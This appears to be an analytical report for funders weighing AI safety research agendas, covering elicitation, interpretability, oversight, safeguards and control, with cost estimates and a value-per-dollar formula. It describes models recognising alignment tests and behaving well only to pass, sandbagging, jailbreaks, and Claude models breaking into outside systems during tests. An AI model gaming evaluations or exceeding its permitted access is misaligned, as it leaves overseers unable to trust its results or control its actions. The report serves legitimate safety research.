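Biology has moved more slowly than hacking. About eighteen months after Anthropic stopped ruling out help with known weapons, it still judged that its models fell short of the threshold for new ones. But MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarises AISI's finding that, in aspects of biology and chemistry, models already far surpassed experts with doctorates. GPT-6 Astra is already close to the threshold on one of OpenAI's tests for the "Critical" level. One release could close the gap, as happened with Zero Energy, and the lower end of the range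 allows for that.

The range for AI research is wide because the evidence conflicts. OpenAI has already given up a weaker version of the claim, and Newsroom America says that METR's October study found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The models' poor results on judgement and Naam's much shorter horizons for real work point the other way. Testers may lose the ability to settle the question even before the models can do the job.

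It is uncertain how much unwritten reasoning a harmful hidden plan would need. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can do work that would take a human about half an hour. A plan to sabotage a company might take days of thought, or much less if an opportunity arose.

### How long research takes to arrive

If better elicitation stays useful for *W* months, a research project's results must reach testers in fewer than *W* months to be of use. Official guidance is the slowest route. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government testing institutes began work in 2024 and finished its first best-practice document, which includes advice on elicitation, in mid-2026. Those two years are longer than almost every window in the table. Even then, AISI had described how to test whole AI systems,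 rather than bare models, as an open question.

Research moves much faster when the researchers also run the tests. AISI was running its hacking tests at far larger token budgets within months of the release of the first models that could use them. Six to twelve months seems a fair guess for a project inside AISI, METR or a developer. An outside team with a new grant has to hire staff and arrange access to models first, so twelve to eighteen months is more realistic, or longer if it wants to publish before anyone uses the method.

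If the window for the biology claim lasts twelve months, a method that reaches testers in eight months is useful for four, and one that takes fifteen arrives too late. A method funded by a new outside grant in January 2027 would therefore probably be too late for both hacking claims in the table, and quite possibly for the biology claim. It could still be ready in time to test hidden planning if that window lasts beyond early 2028. It could also be used on later open-weight releases if it transfers to them. In AISI's experience, elicitation methods transfer poorly, so a way to estimate how much any method misses would probably stay useful longer than a better prompt or scaffold.

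## Comparing elicitation with interpretability and other agendas

An argument that a model is unable to cause harm stops holding once the model gains the ability. An argument that the model would not cause harm even if it could doesn't have this limitation, which is the best reason for a funder to prefer interpretability. A developer would need such an argument in the situation that Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes, where it must decide whether to widely release a model that is capable of extreme harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory.

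Good behaviour on an alignment test is weak evidence of alignment if the model can recognise tests. Suppose that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes with probability *q*. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is misaligned by *q*. If *q* is 0.2, the odds fall to a fifth of their previous value. If a misaligned model nearly always recognises the test and behaves well, *q* is close to 1 and a pass provides almost no evidence. More tests of the same kind don't help, because a misaligned model like this would pass those too. Interpretability could provide a different kind of evidence by showing what the model was computing when it behaved well.

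### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Much of the field put its hopes in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If each feature stood for one concept, researchers could look up which concepts the model was using.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether this helps with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, using the activations of Gemma 2, a small open model. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

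An ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations directly, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded some relevant information.

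Smith and colleagues expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few clean concepts should be harder to mislead. They did find one use for the features, which was to expose accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results in this kind of debugging with simpler methods.

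*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later study, suggests why the features disappoint. It tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them.

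Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was over-invested in sparse autoencoders. This is unusually direct evidence about a misallocation because they had made that investment themselves. However, it concerns only one technique, and their probes were also a form of interpretability.

### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports that the company's interpretability team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a "proxy task" for measuring progress, and tries the simplest tools first. It concedes that it spent much of 2024 judging autoencoders by how well a few features could reconstruct activations, and that this taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

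Another of the team's reasons is that models' behaviour increasingly depends on long chains of reasoning and tool use, which existing techniques handle badly. Networks also compensate when a researcher switches off one part, which makes it hard to tell what that part did. The team cannot rule out that full reverse engineering would succeed with more time and money, and it calls the effort "one bet among several".

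Neel Nanda, who leads the team, is blunter about the original ambition. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises his view as being that the most ambitious vision is probably dead. The forum post *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds* quotes Nanda as not seeing a realistic way to provide "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". An alignment argument resting mainly on interpretability would need those guarantees.

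A funder choosing between elicitation and interpretability therefore has at least three options, because interpretability includes both reverse engineering and more practical work. Reverse engineering might support a lasting alignment argument, but one of the leading teams considers it a long way off. Practical interpretability can help with the next model but supports narrower claims. It also overlaps with elicitation. Google DeepMind's examples of good proxy tasks include finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model and extracting harmful knowledge from a model that refuses to give it, and a grantmaker could fund either project as interpretability or as elicitation.

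### Interpretability before a release

The best example of practical interpretability comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release. Google DeepMind used this example to explain its own change of plan. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

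Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in a model's activations while it runs. They found a pattern for test awareness by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Steering thus lowered *q*, so passing the test was informative again. The researchers did not need a detailed understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts.

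The 8% figure is rough. Steering removed only part of the model's awareness, and the model might have misbehaved more often if steering had removed all of it. But changing activations can also disrupt a model in other ways, which may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind considers telling the two effects apart a core difficulty of the method.

Anthropic has since used interpretability tools to read the internal states of at least four more models during audits. As cheema pointed out, the readings for Mythos 5.2 show how often the model acted on its awareness of a test, but not how much this changed its behaviour. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 did give an estimate of that effect, so a similar experiment on Mythos 5.2 would answer part of cheema's complaint.

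These readings have entered a safety argument, but in a small role. In its August risk report, Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking that severe and pervasive misalignment has not escaped its notice:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial
- the particular training that the current models received
- its alignment assessment

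Interpretability belongs to the last of these, alongside tests of behaviour. None of the report's eight main claims is directly about a model's internal computations. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness, which the internal readings are meant to detect, may be more common than it believes. No leading developer appears to have published an argument that its model is safe mainly because researchers understand how it works.

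### Can people read individual neurons?

Findings from autumn 2026 could revive the more ambitious programme. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, the small computing units in a network's layers, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

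In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues had already questioned the need for autoencoders. They found that describing a model's processing in terms of neurons took no more parts than describing it in terms of autoencoder features.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons were mostly understandable all along. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks the seemingly arbitrary mix of things a neuron responds to is mostly the result of growth. For example, one neuron that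 detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, followed with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This was an easy test, however, because the alternative passages were random text.

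A pseudonymous critic, inneratom-ai (2026), then checked whether the first result holds for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. For checking everything a model is computing, the number matters more than the share, and by that measure larger models are harder to read.

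*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, independently supports Cammarata's main claim. It examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, and adds the name "John" for both. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

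In 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that such methods should be judged by what they can do, and by that standard the results are more modest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steer a model about as well as trained methods. Much as with autoencoders, a simple trained tool is at least as good as neurons when researchers know what they are looking for and have examples of it.

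Neurons need no labels or extra training, so they are useful when nobody has examples. They helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, but neurons also helped to show that most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide it instead. A developer that had used such a method and then argued that its model was safe because it lacked the capability would have been mistaken. Interpretability can therefore expose a bad inability argument, which would be especially useful for open-weight models.

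These findings are only weeks old. They weaken one of Google DeepMind's stated reasons for pessimism, which was superposition. But to argue that a model would not cause harm, a developer has to both label the model's parts and show that no combination of them amounts to a harmful aim. None of these results comes close to showing that.

### Training, oversight and safeguards

Alignment training has an obvious advantage over elicitation and interpretability because it changes the model. A developer rewards the behaviour it wants, and any benefit arrives with the next release. But the approach relies on assumptions listed by Arb Research, including that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment and that a model can't easily deceive people without practice. More training doesn't show whether these assumptions are true, so it can make an alignment argument correct without giving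 the developer much reason to believe it.

A new model can be better than the last in some ways and worse in others. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as a computer-using agent without its production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI on work that they can't judge alone. Anthropic gives three reasons why supervision gets harder as models improve. Experts may disagree about the right answer, their time is expensive, and they make systematic mistakes that a capable model can learn to exploit. One proposed remedy is to have AI assistants help with grading, then use the improved grades to train better assistants. Another is to train a strong model on a weak supervisor's judgements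 and hope that it learns the task rather than the mistakes. Researchers tried this with GPT-4 as the strong model and the much weaker GPT-2 as the supervisor.

Anthropic describes these as open problems. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) point to a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for estimating how reliably weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. A safety case would need such estimates. Scalable oversight would support alignment arguments, and also deference arguments, since people need a way to check an AI adviser. It would also help elicitation, because testers can't train a model to do its best on work that nobody can grade.

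Safeguards have contributed most to recent release decisions, but the evidence for them, like a low capability score, is only as strong as the testing effort behind it. For example, Anthropic reports that it has not found a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is strong evidence only if the search was thorough. Anthropic has also asked for better jailbreak tests that check whether the answers a user extracts would be useful for causing harm, as well as whether the model refused.

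Safeguards do little for open-weight models. Song and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful data can often undo the best techniques for making a model resist tampering.

Control research studies how to use a model safely even if the model is working against its developer. Like safeguards, it supports control arguments, and it needs good elicitation to find the strongest attacks the model could make.

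| Agenda | Argument it mainly supports | Part in decisions so far | When it pays | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation science | Inability, and parts of control | Indirect, through the tests | 6 to 18 months | Under two years for most claims about the strongest models; longer for safeguards and open weights |
| Practical interpretability | Alignment | One input to Anthropic's assessments | Months, with access to the model | As long as the tools work on new models |
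| Reverse engineering | Alignment | None so far | Years, if it works | Potentially very long |
| Alignment training | Alignment | Shapes every model | The next release | Developers must repeat it for each model |
| Scalable oversight | Alignment, deference | Little so far | Uncertain | Longer as models outgrow human graders |
| Safeguards | Control | Main basis for releasing the strongest closed models | At once | Until attackers find a way round |
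| Control research | Control | Informs monitoring inside companies | Fairly soon | Until models can defeat it |

The entries on timing are judgements rather than measurements. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years and especially values results within two to five. Most of the decisions that elicitation could still inform will come sooner than that. The comparison with reverse engineering therefore depends heavily on whether reverse engineering can produce a convincing alignment argument before developers need one. The neuron findings have made that somewhat more likely, but it is still not likely.

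### Expert surveys and priority lists

The most direct expert comparison is somewhat more favourable to elicitation. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, rating the areas they knew from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score for each area.

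| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 7 or 8 |
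| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.4 | 14 or 15 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |

The areas closest to elicitation science are hidden capabilities, which includes sandbagging, and evaluation methods, which includes the effects of scaffolding. Hidden capabilities scored slightly above interpretability, and evaluation methods scored slightly below it. The first difference comes entirely from tractability, where hidden capabilities rated a quarter of a point higher. If one of the seven people who rated interpretability's tractability had answered two points higher, interpretability would have scored above hidden capabilities. The high score for biological and similar tests is based on three people's ratings.

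O'Brien and colleagues concluded that work on dangerous-capability evaluations was "still undercapitalized relative to its importance", and advised funders to support independent evaluations within two years. They did not ask survey respondents how much funding each area already had, so their conclusion is partly an inference. Of the 31 people who favoured these approaches, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent.

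There are other reasons for caution. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited researchers who had written notable papers in each area and asked them to rate areas they knew, so many respondents were probably judging their own field. The respondents also answered before developers stopped citing their models' lack of dangerous biology and hacking skills as evidence of safety. That change may have made the tests they rated most highly less valuable. And the advice is about running independent tests rather than studying how well elicitation works.

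Two other lists set out priorities without ranking them. A committee drafted *The Singapore Consensus* and revised it after several rounds of comments from conference participants. Song and colleagues call for more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities and efficient ways to infer that a model has rare or suppressed ones. They also want scalable interpretability techniques that outperform black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They cite a survey that found too little research on models with deliberately planted flaws, a category that would include many of the experiments on hidden abilities.

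Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they considered important, and calls the result a "tasting menu". The list covers interpretability, oversight, control and robustness at some length. Under capabilities, the team mainly asks for better benchmarks, with human baselines and results that track real-world impact, rather than better elicitation. The omission of elicitation is a little surprising, since Anthropic also wrote at the time that AI systems posed no catastrophic risk mainly because they lacked the necessary capabilities.

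### Whether results change decisions

The main objection to capability testing is that measuring a danger doesn't by itself reduce it. A test's value is roughly the probability that its result changes a decision, multiplied by the harm that the change prevents. If a developer would have released the model with the same safeguards whatever the score, the test prevented no harm, however good the elicitation. If Stein-Perlman is right to doubt that companies act on their results, that probability is low.

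Defenders of evaluations reply that companies and regulators have committed in advance to basing decisions on the results. Song and colleagues write that "consequential deployment decisions are predicated on these assessments". They cite European rules and the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though a company's policy shows only what it has promised to do.

The best evidence for the reply comes from hacking. After tests showed that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any models Anthropic had released, the company set Fable's filters with a wider safety margin, knowing that they would block some harmless requests. It did the same for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, as a temporary measure. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and also restricted access to its most advanced hacking functions. Both companies still released these models, so the results changed the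 terms of release but not the decision to release. Anthropic also did not tighten every limit, and it let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

In biology, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic kept the same safeguards, which was reasonable because the result had barely changed, so the decision is weak evidence for either side.

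The objection is strongest for alignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Partly because of these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, but it still released Fable 5.1. In 2025, steering, an interpretability technique, revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests of Sonnet 4.5 had missed, but Anthropic released that model too.

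Anthropic found the break-ins in transcripts, not through elicitation or interpretability. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. While gathering material to share with METR, it noticed that it had missed some transcripts, and those contained the fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

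The objection that elicitation is worth little because it only measures a model also applies to most current uses of interpretability, which read a model's internal states without changing them. The objection supports alignment training and safeguards over both. But Anthropic needed test results to decide how wide a margin its safeguards should have, so spending on safeguards doesn't remove the need for tests.

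Only part of the credit for that belongs to elicitation science. The decisions on hacking followed from running tests in a domain where success is easy to recognise. To show that elicitation research changed a decision, its supporters would need a case where a better method produced a different result and the developer acted on the difference. It is hard to point to such a case.

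## Working out where the next ten million dollars should go

A funder has to allocate the money without waiting for a clear case of elicitation research changing a decision. But the funder can roughly estimate how likely a project is to change a decision and weigh that against the project's delay and cost.

### A formula for comparing projects

Let *p* be the chance that a project changes a safety decision for the better, and *v* what the better decision is worth for each month it applies. Let *W* be the payoff window in months, *L* the number of months before anyone can use the results, and *C* the cost. The project's value per dollar is then

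*p* × *v* × (*W* − *L*) / *C*

or zero if *L* is longer than *W*.

Health economists account for delay similarly when they ask whether a drug needs more study. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) describes a "decision relevance horizon", usually 5 to 15 years, which analysts shorten by the length of the study and the time needed to implement a decision. In an example from *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, research takes two years and patients benefit from the result for another ten. A two-year study would use up almost every window for elicitation.

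Delay can make a less precise test the better choice. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical tests of whether a chemical is toxic. One costs $5,000 and takes a year, while the other costs $5 million, takes five years and is more precise. When a regulator knows little beforehand, the slow test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion if results came at once. After allowing for delay, the slow test is worth $23.1 billion and the quick one $28.9 billion. The slow test has the higher total value when the regulator already knows more, because it is then much more likely to settle the matter. Similarly, a rough elicitation method may be enough for a model far below a danger threshold, while a model close to the threshold may justify a slower and better method.

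*p* is the hardest input to estimate. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises testers to identify the decision process before designing a test. A funder can ask applicants which decision they hope to change, who makes it and what result would change it. The developer also needs staff who are free to act on the results. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that received evaluation findings every two weeks for five months but changed its live system only three times. This suggests that the firm lacked the capacity to fix problems more than it lacked information, although a policy of bundling changes together would produce the same pattern.

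Returns also fall as spending in an area grows. If each doubling of an area's budget does the same additional good, and the next dollar is worth *m* at the current budget *x*, then after a further *s* of spending the next dollar is worth *m* × *x*/(*x* + *s*).

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, derive a formula that also implies diminishing returns to testing. The chance of noticing that an AI system has passed a danger threshold is 1 − e^(−*S*), where *S* is the tests' total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. If *S* is 1, the chance is 63%. Doubling *S* raises it to 86%, and doubling *S* again raises it to 98%. But doubling the number of tests doubles *S* only if the new tests fail for different reasons from the old ones. If weak elicitation spoils all the tests, adding more helps little, whereas better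 elicitation improves every test.

### Four ways to spend the money

The inputs below are invented for illustration, though real costs and the earlier estimates of windows and delays guided some of them. A better decision about a release or its safeguards counts for 10 points a month. The interpretability programme is meant to inform a bigger decision, whether to trust a model capable of extreme harm, so a better decision there counts for 50 points a month.

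| Option | *C* | *p* | *v* | *W* | *L* | Points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another benchmark | $3 million | 10% | 10 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| A study of elicitation methods | $1 million | 10% | 10 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| A long interpretability programme | $10 million | 1% | 50 | 120 | 60 | 3 |
| Safeguards research | $3 million | 10% | 10 | 24 | 6 | 6 |

The elicitation study comes first, partly because it is cheap and partly because the example assumes a team that already tests models and can start immediately. The benchmark informs the same decisions but costs three times as much and arrives later. Even if its builders finished in five months, as AISI did with Zero Energy, it would score only 4.3.

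Suppose elicitation science now receives $10 million a year and safeguards research $100 million. After elicitation receives another $5 million, the next million spent on it is worth 6 points, the same as the first extra million spent on safeguards. The best split of $10 million is then about $5.7 million for elicitation and $4.3 million for safeguards, which gives 66 points. Spending it all on elicitation gives 62 points and all on safeguards 57, so a funder who chose either one alone would lose fairly little. Spending it all on interpretability gives at most 30 points, and on benchmarks at most 20.

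Two of the probabilities could easily change this ranking. A 10% chance of changing a decision is generous for elicitation research, given its record. At 5%, the study scores 4.5 and falls behind safeguards. The 1% for interpretability is the chance that the programme both works and finishes before developers need it. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and at 3% the programme ties with the elicitation study.

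The window matters as much. If *R* is the value per dollar of the best alternative, elicitation stops winning when the window is shorter than

*L* + *R* × *C* / (*p* × *v*)

In the example, the break-even window is 9 + 6, or 15 months. If the window is shorter than 12 months, the study also falls behind interpretability. Fifteen months is within the estimated ranges for the claims that the strongest models can't help experts make new biological weapons (6 to 18 months) and that models can't plan serious harm unnoticed (6 to 24 months). For an outside team that needs 15 months to deliver, the break-even window is 21 months, which is beyond the top of the range for the biology claim.

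The ranking also depends on how broadly the area is defined. Suppose elicitation science's $10 million is part of a $40 million evaluation field, and the other $30 million pays for benchmarks. If new money were split the same way, a quarter of it would yield 9 points per million and the rest 2, for an average of 3.75. Evaluation as a whole would rank well behind safeguards and only just ahead of interpretability. If elicitation science got only a tenth of the new money, the average would be 2.7 and evaluation would fall behind interpretability too. An elicitation study could therefore be worth funding even if evaluation as a whole has enough money.

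### What the work costs

Several published figures can replace the invented costs. METR (2026) gives the costs of two biology benchmarks and an uplift trial, which tests whether a model helps people do a harmful task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of automated test runs. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a researcher who co-wrote METR's paper on time horizons gives a figure for the cost of human baselines.

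| Work | What the money pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human baselines | Timing people on METR's tasks | Over $150,000, plus bounties and infrastructure |
| Benchmark | The Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million |
| Benchmark | LAB-Bench, on biology research skills | $2.9 million |
| Uplift trial | 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks | $1.9 million |
| Automated runs | One agent trying to replicate 20 machine learning papers | About $9,500 |
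| Automated runs | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 for one run of each, $320,000 for eight |
| Fine-tuning | Eight H100 chips for a month | About $15,000 |

The last figure is calculated from Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 an hour per chip. Computing is a small part of the cost of a fine-tuning study on an open model. Three researchers for a year at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $750,000, so $1 million is a reasonable guess for the whole study.

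Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) estimates that running evaluations is often only about 10% of the total cost, and that most of the effort goes into developing them. The share spent on running them has probably risen as tests have moved from short questions to long agent tasks. But spending more on a run doesn't reliably elicit more capability. On one web-browsing benchmark described by Hugging Face, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%.

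The uplift trial shows how much time such a study can take. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models for laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

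The trial took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models in that time. When the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had already stopped relying on their models being unable to help with known biological weapons. The trial did change opinions. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once forecasters saw the results and each other's predictions. METR adds that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat, but it names no release decision that changed.

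A second trial should be better value, because most of the cost is fixed and adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. METR proposes running one every six months to check what benchmarks suggest. These trials help only if the developer can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so they don't suit open-weight models. The first trial also measured how well novices elicit a model's capabilities, since 40% of those given AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. A low result could therefore come from unskilled users as well as from a weak model.

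### Projects from the published lists

Open Philanthropy published a list of open questions with its 2025 call for evaluation proposals, and expected most grants to run for six months to two years. Researchers have since made progress on some of those questions, including fine-tuning against sandbagging and the returns on larger token budgets. At least five useful projects remain.

1. Finding out when to retest. Open Philanthropy asks which advances in prompting, scaffolding or training should lead a developer to test a released model again. A team could take a few public models and elicit their abilities every three months with the latest methods. The rise in scores would show how long a safety margin lasts, which matters most for open-weight models.

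2. Measuring effort. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried". A funder could pay a dozen testers to work separately on one model for two months and record their scores against the hours they had spent. Wages would come to about $500,000 at the rate assumed earlier. If the early hours predicted the later scores, a developer could estimate what ten times the effort would find.

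3. Finding where extra tokens stop helping. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, recalls that METR staff expected scores on RE-Bench to level off as agents made more attempts, but the scores kept rising. On another benchmark, agents had ten hours to train a model, and several stopped after two to four hours on average although longer runs tended to score higher. METR doesn't know what limits these gains. At about $10 for a hacking run of 50 million tokens, six models could each attempt 100 tasks ten times for $60,000.

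4. Paying people to beat companies' scores. Open Philanthropy suggests bounties for anyone who gets a higher score than a company reported. This would expose poor elicitation directly, and the funder would pay only for successes. It would work badly for dangerous tasks, because the public version of a model usually refuses them.

5. Comparing levels of access. Open Philanthropy also asks which kinds of access evaluators need and which are merely helpful. Researchers could hide an ability in an open model, let one group of testers send only prompts and another fine-tune the weights, and compare what the groups find. No developer would have to agree to anything.

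At roughly $1 million each, these projects would use most of the $5.7 million in the example. Finding people to do them may be harder than paying for them. METR concludes from the uplift trial that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talent, especially in operations, rather than cost. A funder with more money than good applicants should compare projects by their value per hour of staff time rather than per dollar.

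### Common mistakes

A proposal's budget and promised result usually show whether it would fund a benchmark or an elicitation study, which are easy to confuse. The grant is for a benchmark if most of the money goes to people who write questions and the result is a score for each new model. An elicitation study should produce an estimate of how much capability a method misses. *The Evals Gap* supports both, but it recommends funding the development of evaluations first and the science second.

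Applicants who ignore delay tend to say when they will submit a paper but not when a tester will first use the method. In the example, raising the delay from 9 months to 15 cuts the elicitation study's value from 9 points per million to 3. Delay also reduces the value of benchmarks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls a task suite "nearly saturated", though METR had expanded it only in January. The author who gave the cost of METR's baselines wanted human times for every task, but expected METR to "move to a different safety case framework" before it had them.

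Some projects depend on access that the developer hasn't agreed to in writing, such as fine-tuning a closed model or reading its raw reasoning. If the chance of getting access is one in four, the elicitation study's value falls to 2.25 points per million, below that of the interpretability programme. A funder can hold back most of the money until the company agrees, or ask the team to start with an open model.

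A funder should also avoid paying for work that developers would do anyway. They are likely to do it when a company's product team would want the result as much as its safety team would. Vervaart makes a related point about drug trials, that society doesn't bear the cost of a study if the manufacturer has already committed to paying for it. The funder should likewise leave out any benefit that would have arrived without the grant. If developers had a two-in-three chance of getting the same elicitation result just as soon, the study would be worth 3 points per million instead of 9. Companies may also do safeguards research anyway, since they need safeguards to release their strongest models. If they would have done half of that work in time, its value would fall from 6 points per million to 3, and the break-even window for elicitation would shorten from 15 months to 12.
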